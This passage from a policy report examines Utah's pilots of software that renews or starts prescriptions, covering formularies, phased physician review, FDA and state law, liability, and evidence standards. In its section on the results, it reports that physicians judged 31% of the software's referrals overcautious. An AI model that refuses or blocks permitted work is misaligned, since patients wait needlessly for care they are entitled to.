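| Digestion and nutrition | 32 | omeprazole, vitamin D |
| Mental and brain health | 21 | sertraline, donepezil |
| Women's health | 15 | contraceptive pills, estradiol |
| Metabolic | 12 | metformin, levothyroxine |
| Eyes | 8 | latanoprost |
| Men's health | 7 | finasteride, sildenafil |
| Blood thinners | 5 | apixaban, clopidogrel |

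The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) describes four exclusions: controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics, and drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring. Several physicians and pharmacists licensed in Utah reviewed the drug list before launch, and the company removed the other drugs they considered too risky.

The last exclusion seems inconsistent with the list. Patients on metformin need regular kidney tests, and doctors use a blood test to set the dose of levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone. The memorandum gives kidney results for people on metformin as an example of what a full health record adds. The list also includes a headache tablet containing butalbital, a barbiturate that can cause dependence, although the company proposed to focus on drugs with low potential for abuse. It also includes ketorolac tablets, a painkiller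 that patients should take for no more than five days. The list alone would not stop the software from renewing ketorolac, but the agreement's limit on the number of renewals for each drug may well do so.

A list also treats each drug separately. Sildenafil and nitroglycerin are both on it, and a man who takes them together can have a dangerous drop in blood pressure. Doctronic checks for such combinations at every renewal, but it can catch one only if it has information about both drugs.

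Many of the safest drugs on the list, such as loratadine for hay fever, are available to Americans without a prescription. Renewing them by software is low-risk, but few people would come to harm without it. The drugs that are most dangerous to run out of are often also dangerous to renew when a fact about the patient is missing. Apixaban prevents strokes in people with an irregular heartbeat, so a lapse could disable someone for life, but renewing it for a patient who has begun to bleed internally could kill her. Limiting the list to harmless drugs would therefore remove much of the reason for the programme.

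### The first 250 patients

The agreement reduces physicians' involvement in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every renewal, after the software has issued it |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month, plus a quarterly analysis of referred cases |

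Reports differ on what the number 250 refers to. Axios reported that Doctronic was requiring physicians to review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class. With nine groups of drugs, that would come to 2,250 reviews. The agreement applies the number to patients across the whole programme, and *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary first published in *JAMA Health Forum*, describes the requirement the same way. Doctronic may have chosen to do more than the agreement requires.

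The difference matters because 250 patients are few for such a long list of drugs. If each patient renewed two drugs, physicians would review 500 renewals, or fewer than three per drug on average. Most would be for a handful of common drugs, such as atorvastatin and lisinopril. The first phase could end before any physician had checked a renewal of colchicine, a gout drug whose poisonous dose is close to its useful dose.

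In each phase, Doctronic must measure how often the software approves requests, how often physicians agree with it, and whether prescriptions reach the pharmacy. In later phases, it must also track waiting times, customer satisfaction, and requests for a physician from patients and pharmacists. The agreement doesn't set a required level for any of these measures, and none of them covers patients' health. However, Doctronic must report any harm it learns about and, in the third phase, review clinical outcomes once a year.

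Doctronic's software has so far renewed prescriptions in Utah only under a physician's supervision, though some coverage has suggested otherwise. In July, Constantin (2026) wrote in *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* that Utah was letting a chatbot renew prescriptions "without a doctor". A physician still had to authorise every renewal at that point, but the Associated Press reported that the company expected to automate them fully soon. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that the pilot was still in its first phase in August, seven months after launch, and there was no sign by early November that this had changed.

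That is a surprisingly long first phase for a company that says its website serves tens of thousands of people a day. Either fewer than 250 people had requested a renewal by August, or physicians had continued to approve renewals beyond the minimum. The agreement ran for 12 months from 24 October 2025 and allowed one extension of up to a year. It is unclear whether the state has granted one.

Fierce Healthcare also reported that physicians would check only 10% of cases in the second phase. That would be a much weaker safeguard than the one in the agreement, and it does not match what the Utah Department of Commerce (2026) told the medical board in April.

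### Four agreement rates from one set of results

In May the state published results from the first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician. News reports then quoted agreement rates of 91%, 97% and 69%, which have different denominators. They are easier to follow for 1,000 requests:

| What happened | Requests |
|---|---|
| **The software recommended renewal** | **720** |
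| The first physician agreed | 655 |
| The first physician wanted more information, but a second found the renewal appropriate | 43 |
| Neither physician found it appropriate on the information available | 22 |
| **The software referred the request** | **280** |
| The physician agreed that it needed referral | 193 |
| The physician thought the software too cautious | 87 |

The 91% is the first physician's agreement with recommended renewals (655 of 720). The 97% counts a renewal as appropriate if either physician approved it (698 of 720). The 69% is the first physician's agreement with referrals (193 of 280). TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* makes clear that this is a share of cases, although Fierce Healthcare's wording, "69% of physicians", suggests a share of doctors. Across renewals and referrals, the first physician agreed with the software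 on 848 of 1,000 requests, or 85%. Neither report gives the actual number of cases, and Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small.

The 97% is the least informative of these figures. Fierce Healthcare reports that a second physician looked at renewals the first had not approved, so the software's decision could still be counted as correct after one physician had rejected it. If a second physician had also checked the 655 approvals, she would probably have questioned some of them. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, makes a better comparison, finding that reviewers agreed with the software as often as they agreed with each other. That is reassuring about the software's judgement, but it doesn't show whether the software and the reviewers had enough information to judge.

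Physicians judged whether each renewal was appropriate from the information the software had gathered. If the man on metformin had been one of the 720, a reviewer would have read that he felt well and had passed a kidney test within the year. She would probably have approved the renewal, and the state would have counted a dangerous renewal as agreement between physician and software. In 9% of recommended renewals, the first physician asked for something more, such as a laboratory result. That figure may be more useful than the agreement rate because it shows how often a doctor found the interview insufficient.

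The disagreements do not seem to have been serious. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported that none of them rated higher than "minor-to-moderate risk" and that it had heard of no serious safety incidents. But Doctronic supplied the ratings, and its own physicians did the reviews. The office has since begun an independent evaluation. Incident reports would also miss much of the relevant harm, since a patient whose kidneys worsen over several months may never connect the decline with a renewal.

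At that stage the office did not have robust evidence of benefits. It had heard favourable comments about the service's round-the-clock availability and support for several languages, but had left measuring most benefits to later phases. The results therefore cannot show whether the renewals prevented lapses in treatment.

Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more requests, since physicians had found 87 of the referrals (31%) overcautious. This would spare some patients a needless wait. But the same change could also let through some of the 193 requests that did need a physician, and the published results would no longer describe the software in use. The state's office wrote that it isn't "rushing to see" overcaution reduced.

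### What a pharmacy record leaves out

A fill record shows which drugs pharmacies have dispensed, in what dose and when. For the man on metformin, it shows six years of tablets collected on time, which makes him look like an ideal candidate for automatic renewal. A full health record from his doctors and the hospital could also contain:

- his kidney result of 27, along with earlier results that show how fast his kidneys are failing;
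- blood pressure and heart rate over time;
- new diagnoses that he might not mention or know about;
- reactions to drugs, including one that made him stop after a single dose;
- discharge notes, which may show that the hospital stopped a drug that still looks active in pharmacy data;
- a doctor's concern that he is not taking his tablets, or is passing them on to someone else.

In its May memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered three options: require Doctronic to retrieve the patient's record or hold a free telehealth appointment (Option A), require it only to recommend these steps and note why patients decline (Option B), or change nothing (Option C). The office chose Option B, mainly to keep the service open to patients whose records Doctronic could not retrieve.

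Two of its other reasons are weak. It argued that the formulary already leaves out the drugs for which a record matters most, but metformin, which is one of those drugs, was on the list. It also pointed out that physicians review every renewal in the first phase. But they work largely from what the software has collected, and their first-phase review cannot justify a rule meant to continue into the second phase, when physicians review prescriptions after they have gone out.

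Even Option A might not protect the man on metformin. If his hospital could not share its records, he would have a telehealth appointment instead, and the clinician would learn about his kidneys only by asking about the hospital stay or ordering a test. Option B would at least show how many patients refuse to share their records and why, but those patients could still get renewals without the missing test results.

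### Stricter rules for some drugs

The same memorandum proposed stricter rules for drugs that members of Utah's medical and pharmacy boards had criticised:

| Drugs | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Flecainide and similar drugs for abnormal heart rhythms | Remove them from the formulary. |
| The blood thinners apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel | Ask about bleeding, signs of a brain haemorrhage, new painkillers and planned procedures before every renewal, and refer any "yes" to a physician. Limit the first supply to 30 days. Require current laboratory results, a physician visit at about day 90 and a physician's review twice a year after that. |
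| Steroids such as prednisone and methylprednisolone | Never renew a short, tapering course automatically. For long-term prednisone, require a physician visit at day 60 and every three months after that, with checks on blood sugar, bone density and the adrenal glands. |
| The diuretic chlorthalidone | Require a blood test within 30 days of the first renewal, and a physician visit at day 90 to check blood pressure and salts such as potassium. |

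Besides the removal of flecainide, Utah's slides for the medical board list a "clarification of process on certain drugs". These rules address missing information better than Option B does, because renewal depends on a test result instead of the patient's memory. They also keep a physician involved, so the software would handle only some of the renewals between visits for these drugs.

The rules are patchy, however. The original list includes several diuretics besides chlorthalidone. Its close relative hydrochlorothiazide can also lower potassium and sodium, and spironolactone can raise potassium to a dangerous level, but the memorandum proposed no blood test for either. It named three blood thinners but not ticagrelor. It added nothing for metformin or lisinopril, although the office had cited kidney results as a reason to want fuller records for metformin and some blood pressure drugs.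 The office seems to have responded to the drugs its critics mentioned. A systematic review would determine, for each drug on the list, which fact could make it dangerous and whether the software can obtain that fact from someone other than the patient.

When the software cannot get the information it needs, a shorter supply may be safer than either a full renewal or a refusal. The proposed 30-day first supply for blood thinners works this way, and a Utah pharmacist is already allowed to supply 30 days of a regular drug in an emergency. If Doctronic gave the man on metformin a 30-day supply and required a kidney test before giving him more, he would not run out while waiting for the test, and he would take the wrong drug for one month instead of three. He would still face some risk during that month, and the plan would fail if he could not get a test in time.

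### Choosing patients as well as drugs

The Doctronic agreement limits drugs much more strictly than patients. A user must live in Utah, prove their identity and already have a prescription, but the agreement excludes no one by age or diagnosis. It relies on the interview to identify patients who need a physician.

Legion Health's psychiatric pilot selects patients more carefully than Doctronic does. It accepts only stable patients who have a psychiatrist, and it refers those with warning signs such as mania to a clinician. Doctronic's original list contained 11 antidepressants, so someone with depression could qualify to renew the same kind of drug there without meeting Legion's conditions.

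This matters for a patient who takes an antidepressant and has recently been diagnosed with bipolar disorder, since antidepressants can set off mania in some people with the disorder. The state's memorandum gives bipolar disorder as an example of a diagnosis that a patient may not volunteer. A psychiatrist treating her would know about it, but Doctronic would depend on her answers. Legion's screening has a similar weakness between appointments, because people entering a manic episode often feel unusually well and may report that all is fine. Selecting stable patients lowers the risk at enrolment, but someone still has to notice if their condition changes later.

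### Starting a drug for acne

In October, Utah went beyond renewals and allowed Nolla Health's software to issue first prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review and prices from $4.99 a month, according to Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. The pilot lasts one year and covers only treatments that patients apply to the skin, as Sunil (2026) reported in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*. Physicians approve every prescription in the first stage, so here too the headlines describe the goal more than the present arrangement. Doctronic's early results had no outside evaluation. The state announced outside evaluators at the same time as its new pilots, according to Stevens (2026), in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*.

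An initial prescription is usually riskier than a renewal, but the drug can matter more than whether the patient has taken it before. If software mistakes another rash for acne and prescribes an acne cream, the patient will probably have irritated skin and lose a few weeks, but can see the problem and stop using the cream. An unsuitable renewal of rivaroxaban could cause a fatal bleed. Acne creams are a sensible place to test whether software can start treatment safely, but good results would show little about whether it can safely start lisinopril, which requires blood tests and may cause harm that is invisible at first.

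Companies will still want to cite success with one drug as a reason to add the next. Doctronic's other co-founder, Matt Pavelle, told Fierce Healthcare that he hopes to add injectable drugs for diabetes and weight loss once the system has proved safe. The state's slides mention about 40 proposals for new pilots. Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law, now sits on the state's advisory group. TechTarget reported that she has warned of "scope creep", in which vendors may be able to make substantial changes to an AI system already in use with less scrutiny than it first faced.

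The agreement lets the director of the AI office amend Doctronic's proposal in writing, after consulting the licensing division. This makes it easy to remove a drug like flecainide or add a new one. Because the phases are based on the number of patients, a drug added in the third phase would start with physicians checking only 5–10% of renewals, unless the amendment required more. Utah could close this gap by making each new drug start with full physician review, whatever phase the rest of the programme has reached.

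## Who may prescribe, and who answers for harm?

Utah can amend its agreement with Doctronic at any time, but the agreement changes only Utah's rules. States license the people who practise medicine and decide which of them may prescribe. Federal law controls prescription drugs and any software that counts as a medical device.

Section 503(b) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (21 U.S.C. 353(b)) allows a pharmacist to dispense a prescription drug only on the order of a "practitioner licensed by law to administer such drug", or as a refill that the prescriber has authorised. Dispensing it any other way is a federal offence because the drug then counts as "misbranded".

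A company that wants its software to prescribe can lobby Congress to change the federal rule, as H.R. 238 would, or put a licensed person's name on every prescription. Doctronic has done the second, and its *Terms of Service* make a physician from an affiliated medical group the named prescriber of each Utah renewal, "whether or not that physician reviews an individual renewal". The software authorises renewals under that physician's protocol.

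Physicians already delegate some treatment decisions through standing orders, which can let a nurse vaccinate people the physician never meets. But the nurse also has a licence and can lose it. It is unsettled whether a physician can delegate the same kind of decision to software and still count as the practitioner who prescribed the drug.

### Which software the FDA exempts

Device law covers software that its maker intends for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. In 2016 Congress exempted some clinical decision support, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. The guidance is not binding, but it shows companies where the FDA plans to enforce the law. According to the full text, which a regulatory consultancy reproduces in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), exempt software has to pass four tests:

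1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing or continuous glucose readings. A single laboratory result is acceptable.
2. It works with ordinary medical information about a patient, or with accepted sources such as guidelines and published studies.
3. It gives recommendations to a health care professional without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
4. It lets the professional check the basis for a recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

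A health care professional here is a person with a licence, registration or certificate, such as a physician, nurse or pharmacist. The table shows how the tests apply to three kinds of product.

| Product | Likely status | Deciding point |
|---|---|---|
| A tool that advises physicians | Often exempt | Can the physician check the reasons for its advice? |
| A chatbot for patients | A device, if its maker intends it to recommend diagnoses or treatment | A patient is not a health care professional. |
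| A system that renews drugs without prior review | Probably a device | No professional considers a recommendation before the renewal takes effect. |

The FDA's examples of exempt software include a tool that flags low potassium when a physician prescribes the heart drug digoxin. A tool that warned a physician about metformin and a kidney result of 27 would be similar, so it should be exempt too. It would lose the exemption if it also read scans, or if it alerted the physician to a suspected stroke, since a physician in an emergency has little time to check the basis for the alert.

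The fourth test is harder for a language model to pass. The FDA recommends telling physicians what data the developer used, how it validated the software, how the logic applies to this patient and what information is missing. A list of citations covers only part of that. Software can also pass the test even if physicians don't check its advice. In Chanda's study, source passages misled some of the physicians who read them.

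Whether a patient chatbot is regulated as a medical device depends largely on how its maker describes it. Doctronic says its free chatbot offers general health information to help people talk to a physician, and tells users that it does not provide diagnosis or treatment. Such wording may help keep a chatbot outside device law, though the FDA can also consider the company's advertising. The FDA also chooses not to enforce the rules for some low-risk patient software. A wrong answer about whether to stop taking metformin is equally dangerous however the company describes its product.

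Doctronic's renewal software may change legal status as the Utah pilot progresses. In the first phase, it makes a recommendation and a physician decides, so the company can argue that the software is decision support. In the second phase, the prescription takes effect before a physician sees it. Doctronic could reply that a pharmacist is also a health care professional and may question any renewal, but the pharmacist receives an authorisation to dispense, not advice about whether to authorise.

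Doctronic might instead argue that renewing prescriptions is clerical work, because Congress also exempted some administrative software. That argument became harder to make when the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote in its May memorandum that Doctronic was in effect "exercising the clinical judgment" that exposes people to malpractice claims.

The FDA is still deciding how to regulate generative AI. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper and asked for comments on how to assess medical devices that use generative AI before sale and monitor them afterwards. According to the law firm Covington (2026), the paper links risk to how strongly software directs its user or acts on its own, and to how much harm a wrong output could cause. By those criteria, renewing a blood thinner without review would be much riskier than explaining a laboratory result.

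### A cleared device that talks to patients

The law firm McGuireWoods reports that in June 2026 UpDoc announced what it called the first cleared software device with a patient-facing language model. The FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database shows that UpDoc had received clearance on 23 December 2025, as a drug dose calculator.

UpDoc is prescription-only software that helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. A clinician first sets the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood sugar targets and the rule for changing the dose. The patient then reports readings, meals and symptoms by voice or text, and the software calculates the next instruction from the clinician's settings.

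The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* does not mention language models. It describes a conversation service and a separate clinical service, and requires the dosing logic to remain "deterministic", meaning the same inputs always produce the same dose. The language model presumably handles the conversation while fixed rules calculate the insulin dose. The FDA cleared the product because it was substantially equivalent to an older insulin device. UpDoc submitted software tests and studies of whether people could use it safely, but the summary lists clinical studies as "not applicable".

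When the FDA cleared UpDoc, it may have assessed the dosing rules without evaluating the language model as a source of medical advice. That may explain why MedTech Dive reported, after the FDA published its discussion paper, that no device on the market used generative AI "in a regulated way". UpDoc's clearance is therefore not a precedent for letting a model diagnose a patient or decide alone whether someone should keep taking a drug.

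The clearance lets UpDoc add languages, new insulin products and certain dosing features without a fresh application, provided that each change passes tests the FDA has already accepted. That could solve part of the problem of licensing software that changes after it has been examined. But showing that an update has preserved a fixed dosing rule is much easier than showing that a new language model will still ask every patient the right questions.

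A renewal service could also copy UpDoc's division of labour. The physician treating the man on metformin could authorise a year's supply as long as his kidney results stay above a level she sets. Software would then look for the result and apply her rule, or refer him to her if it found no result.

### Can a state waive federal device law?

Utah relaxed its rules on professional licensing, scope of practice, professional conduct and telehealth prescribing for Doctronic, according to *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, an analysis by the law firm Dinsmore. These are all state rules, and on one view they are the only kind a state can relax, because federal law overrides conflicting state law. If the renewal software is a medical device, it needs whatever authorisation the FDA requires, even with Utah's permission.

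The opposing view is that the pilot needs no federal waiver because it is medical practice, which states regulate. Doctronic's terms support this by describing each renewal as the practice of medicine by the named physician. The FDA also lent this view some support when, as Dinsmore reports, the agency declined to comment on the pilot because it considered the issue outside its purview. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* describes wider doubts among legal experts about the agency's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties.

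The first view is legally stronger. A radiologist practises medicine when she reads a scan, yet the scanner is still a device. Similarly, a prescription renewal could be both an act of medical practice and the output of a regulated product. But the FDA chooses where to enforce the law, and it has not intervened in Utah. Doctronic is therefore tolerated rather than exempt, and a future FDA commissioner could end that tolerance.

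Other federal action could affect the pilot. Sheppard Mullin's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* discusses a December 2025 presidential order telling agencies to look for state AI laws that obstruct national policy. The law firm thinks Utah's permissive approach may suit the order's aims, but could conflict with uniform safety standards if the federal government later sets them.

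### Four kinds of state law

State legislators introduced more than 280 AI bills affecting health care in the first half of 2026. By the end of July, governors in 22 states had signed 33 of them (Tanner, 2026, *States split on regulating AI in medicine*). Most of the relevant laws, from 2025 and 2026, take one of four approaches.

**Disclosure.** Utah requires Doctronic to tell users they are dealing with generative AI. Texas requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to review its output and disclose its use to patients. These rules help patients decide how far to trust an answer but don't improve the answer itself.

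**Bans on posing as a clinician.** A California law in force since January 2026 bars AI developers from using titles, letters or phrases that falsely imply a licensed person is giving the advice. The law does not stop a chatbot from suggesting a drug.

**Bans on AI therapy.** *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. Doctronic's free chatbot will not discuss mental health concerns with people in Illinois or Nevada, but they can still book one of its physicians.

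Utah's agreements with Doctronic, Legion Health and Nolla Health are supervised pilots. Doctronic's original formulary included the antidepressant sertraline, so the company could use AI to help renew prescriptions for it in Utah while its chatbot refused to discuss depression in Illinois.

These differences are partly an advantage, because other states can learn from Utah's results before copying its pilot. But Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, told Tanner that companies facing 50 sets of rules may decide that smaller states are "not worth it". Patients in sparsely populated states, where doctors are often hardest to reach, could then be the last to get any service that proves safe.

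### Europe, Britain and China

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation has no equivalent of the American exemption for advice that a clinician can check. Under its Rule 11, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa, so an outside body must assess it. It is class IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health, and class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. A tool that advises on metformin could therefore face more scrutiny in Europe than in the United States, even if a physician makes every decision.

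The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including risk management, record-keeping and a design that lets people oversee them. High-risk systems include medical devices that need outside assessment and systems that triage emergency patients. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as emergency triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Device law applies in the meantime. Human oversight under the Act does not necessarily mean that a clinician approves each decision, but under EU medicines law a prescription is by definition issued by a qualified professional.

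In the United Kingdom, the Human Medicines Regulations 2012 list who may prescribe, including doctors, dentists, and nurses and pharmacists with the right qualification, but not software. The Medical Devices Regulations 2002 separately cover software with a medical purpose. The National Health Service also reduces renewals more simply, by letting a prescriber authorise up to a year of repeat supplies in advance. The pharmacist checks before each supply whether anything has changed.

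China has the most explicit restriction. Its National Health Commission's 2022 rules for online care require the physician who sees the patient to write the prescription personally. They forbid using AI to generate prescriptions automatically or to replace the physician in the consultation. Under earlier rules from 2018, online physicians may treat only returning patients with certain common or chronic illnesses, and must have records that confirm the diagnosis, though those records might not include a recent test from another hospital. Utah decided not to apply much of what China requires of these physicians to software that renews prescriptions.

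### Who pays for one wrong renewal?

Suppose the pilot has reached its third phase and the software renews the man's metformin prescription for another 90 days. Six weeks later an ambulance takes him to hospital with a dangerous build-up of acid in his blood. He spends two weeks in intensive care, survives, and wants compensation.

Doctronic would be an obvious company to sue. The patient could argue that its interview should have included a question about hospital blood tests, and that this question would have prevented his injury. The company could reply, as Utah has in defending the pilot, that clinicians often renew drugs with no better information. He might also claim that the software was a defective product, which could mean he need not prove carelessness, but US courts disagree about whether software is a product. The EU has settled that question with a new directive, which makes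 developers liable for defective software, including AI, that they put on the market after 9 December 2026.

Until recently, Doctronic's terms could have obstructed such a claim. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic stated in them that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and that its services did not create a doctor–patient relationship. It also capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. At $4 a renewal, the man would have needed more than 50 renewals in six months to raise the cap. The office proposed deleting the malpractice clause entirely, and removing the doctor–patient disclaimer and the cap for renewals.

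Doctronic has since rewritten the terms. The $200 cap still applies to the free chatbot, but not to Utah renewals, for which the company limits its liability to the amount of its insurance. Doctronic now recognises a relationship between the patient and the named physician, but still excludes punitive damages to the extent that the law allows. A patient who knowingly gives false or incomplete information may have to cover the company's losses, but this should not affect the man on metformin, because nobody had told him his result.

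The physician is the next possible defendant. In the first phase, she would have approved this renewal herself, and a court would ask whether a careful physician would have looked for more information. In the third phase, she may never have seen the renewal, yet her name is on the prescription and the terms describe it as her medical practice. She could still be at fault for a poor protocol or for failing to act on earlier errors.

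*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups are lobbying the FDA to make developers, rather than physicians, responsible for the safety and performance of these devices. They argue that developers are best placed to evaluate them. Under a similar principle from the American Medical Association, Doctronic would bear most of the blame for a question its software failed to ask, while a physician who ignored a kidney result on her screen would bear more of the blame for that error.

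The pharmacist would probably bear little responsibility. Her records would show only six years of regular metformin, so she would have no obvious reason to send the renewal to a physician. She would bear much more if she dispensed sildenafil to a man whose record at the same pharmacy showed nitroglycerin. The hospital could be more at fault than anyone in the pilot, because its staff found the dangerous result and did not tell the patient taking metformin.

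Suing Utah would be difficult because the state's immunity law generally protects it from claims over licences and similar approvals. Doctronic also tells patients in its terms that the agreement is not a state endorsement. Officials who approve a weak safeguard may therefore face political consequences but are unlikely to have to pay for a patient's care.

The remaining limits matter most if the same fault harms many people. Under Doctronic's terms, patients give up jury trials and group lawsuits, and must take most disputes to individual arbitration unless they opt out in writing within 30 days of registering or accepting the terms. If 400 people received the same unsafe renewal, each might have to prove separately that the software was at fault. An insurance policy that paid up to $3 million in total would provide an average of $7,500 per patient, far less than the cost of two weeks in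 intensive care. Before allowing renewals without prior review, Utah could require enough insurance to cover a fault that affects many patients, and let those patients bring their claims together.

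## What evidence would show where model advice is safe?

Before a company's software renews metformin without a physician, the company should have to show that the software usually decides correctly and that patients come to no more harm than they would without it. Researchers can test this in seven ways, which the table lists roughly from weakest to strongest. The exception is monitoring, which is listed last because it happens last. It is worse than a randomised trial at showing what caused a harm, but it covers far more patients.

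| Method | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Written tests | Whether the model knows that an eGFR of 27 rules out metformin | Whether it would obtain that result from a patient or a record |
| Simulated patients | Whether it asks about hospital stays, over thousands of conversations | How real patients would answer |
| Trials with real users | Whether people supply the right facts and understand the reply | What happens to their health, if they are acting out a scenario |
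| Silent running beside clinicians | Whether it works on a clinic's real requests and data | Whether anyone would follow its advice |
| Supervised use | How often clinicians change its decisions, and why | How safe it would be without them |
| Randomised trials with health outcomes | Whether patients do better or worse because of it | Rare harms, unless the trial is enormous |
| Monitoring after release | Rare harms, and faults that appear after a change | Whether the software caused a harm, since its users chose it themselves |

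Most studies provide only the kinds of evidence near the top of the table. A systematic review by S. F. Chen and colleagues (*Nature Medicine*, 2026) found 4,609 peer-reviewed studies of language models in clinical medicine from January 2022 to September 2025. Only 1,048 of those studies (23%) used data from real patients, and 19 (0.4%) were prospective randomised trials, according to *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (Xie, Tang and colleagues, 2026), which cites the review. The count ends too early to include the randomised trial at Penda Health.

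Prescribing has received even less attention. *Large language models in healthcare quality management* summarises an earlier review of 519 studies, in which prescriptions made up 0.2% of the applications tested.

### What a high score can hide

A model can do well on a written case without reading most of it. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 only the openings of 50 diagnostic cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, all published after its training data ended. A typical case is about 1,080 words long. Given roughly the first 40 words, GPT-5 included the correct diagnosis in a list of ten for 42% of the cases, but ranked the correct diagnosis first in only 12%. Given equally short openings, it earned at least 80% of the available points on four of five questions about managing patients. Those questions come from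 the set of management cases on which o1-preview had its widest lead over physicians.

Some of this is real skill, since experienced physicians also recognise familiar patterns early. But Buckley and colleagues suspect that the scoring rules reward good guesses and that the management questions revealed important details. A case that a model can solve from the first two sentences doesn't test whether the model would revise its answer after reading a kidney result further down. The researchers recommend tests that release facts gradually and give credit for revising a first impression.

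An overall score can also hide poor prescribing. Xie and colleagues compared 16 models with 60 practitioners of traditional Chinese medicine on 60 outpatient cases. Five senior practitioners scored the answers without knowing who had written them, and DeepSeek-R1 scored above the physicians' average in 58 cases. But the models' prescriptions differed from the physicians' in the choice of herbs, the doses and the treatment strategy. A regulator who saw only the scores would not have known to investigate these differences. The differences do not prove that the models were wrong, and the study did not test whether any of the prescriptions worked.

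Better test design removes some of these weaknesses. McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare*, advise researchers to test models on consecutive real patients, who include the unclear cases that textbooks omit, and to run each case several times. Researchers should also remove from each record anything that happened after the decision, because sepsis is easy to spot when the record shows that a doctor has started antibiotics.

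Simulated patients can test the questions a model asks as well as its answers. A researcher could have another model play the man on metformin, tell it to mention his hospital stay only if asked, and run the conversation 1,000 times. But McKinney and colleagues note that simulated patients usually need to be validated themselves, and those in Bean and colleagues' study did not predict how real users would fail. A simulated man who always understands the question and remembers his hospital stay would make the model being tested look safer than it is.

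### Running silently beside clinicians

In a silent trial, software works on a clinic's real cases but nobody acts on its answers. *Artificial intelligence in context* (2025) lists what a clinic can learn this way, including how well the software performs on local patients, whether it fits the clinic's routine and where to set its risk thresholds. For prescription renewals, a silent trial might reveal, without putting any patient at risk, that kidney results from one hospital never reach the software.

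Such trials are rare for medical AI of any kind. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 from 2015 to 2025. Most reported technical measures of accuracy, and far fewer checked the software's answers against what turned out to be true in the clinic. That check is essential for renewals, because the software and a physician can agree on a wrong answer.

To test software that interviews patients, a clinic could ask patients to complete the interview, hide the software's decision, and have a physician decide from the full health record. The test could not run entirely in the background, because patients have to talk to the software, but it would show how often the interview missed a fact in the record. The published results of Utah's pilot do not include that figure.

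### What 250 renewals without an error can show

Supervised use also produces evidence, but less than it may seem to. If physicians review 250 of the software's renewals and find no serious error, the true rate of serious errors could still be about 1.2%. At that rate, a run of 250 renewals without a serious error would happen about one time in 20, and statisticians conventionally rule out a rate only if such a run would be rarer than that. The exact limit is the value of *p* for which (1 − *p*)²⁵⁰ = 0.05, but dividing three by the number of cases gives almost the same answer.

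Across 20,000 renewals, a rate of 1.2% would mean 240 serious errors. Nothing suggests that Doctronic's rate is that high, but 250 reviews without a serious error could not rule it out. If the next 1,000 renewals were also free of serious errors, the upper limit would fall to about 0.24%.

The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every serious error. If they recognise only two in three, 250 reviews count as only about 167, and the limit rises to 1.8%. If an error depends on a fact that no reviewer can see, such as a kidney result at another hospital, more reviews will not reveal it.

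Ruling out rare errors takes far more cases. To show that fewer than 1 renewal in 10,000 is seriously wrong, a company needs to review about 30,000 renewals without finding a serious error, or about 47,000 if reviewers find one. At two minutes each, 30,000 reviews would take physicians 1,000 hours, which a large company could afford. But a sample drawn from the whole formulary gives much weaker evidence about any one drug. If metformin accounts for one renewal in 20, the sample would include only 1,500 metformin renewals. Even if none of them had a serious error, the rate for that drug could still be as high as 0.2%.

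### How large a trial would have to be

Even a perfect set of reviews would not show that patients stay healthier. For that, researchers could randomly assign people who need a renewal either to the software or to their usual clinic, and count treatment failures such as hospital admissions and long gaps without tablets. Suppose that 2% of patients fail treatment in ordinary care, and that a regulator would accept software whose failure rate is no more than 0.5 percentage points higher. The number of patients needed in each group is:

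(1.96 + 1.28)² × 2 × 0.02 × 0.98 ÷ 0.005² ≈ 16,500

The 1.96 means that software that is really 0.5 percentage points worse than ordinary care has at most a 2.5% chance of passing, and the 1.28 means that equally good software has a 90% chance. The product of 0.02 and 0.98 measures how much results vary by chance when 2% of patients fail. The margin is 0.005, and halving it would quadruple the number of patients needed.

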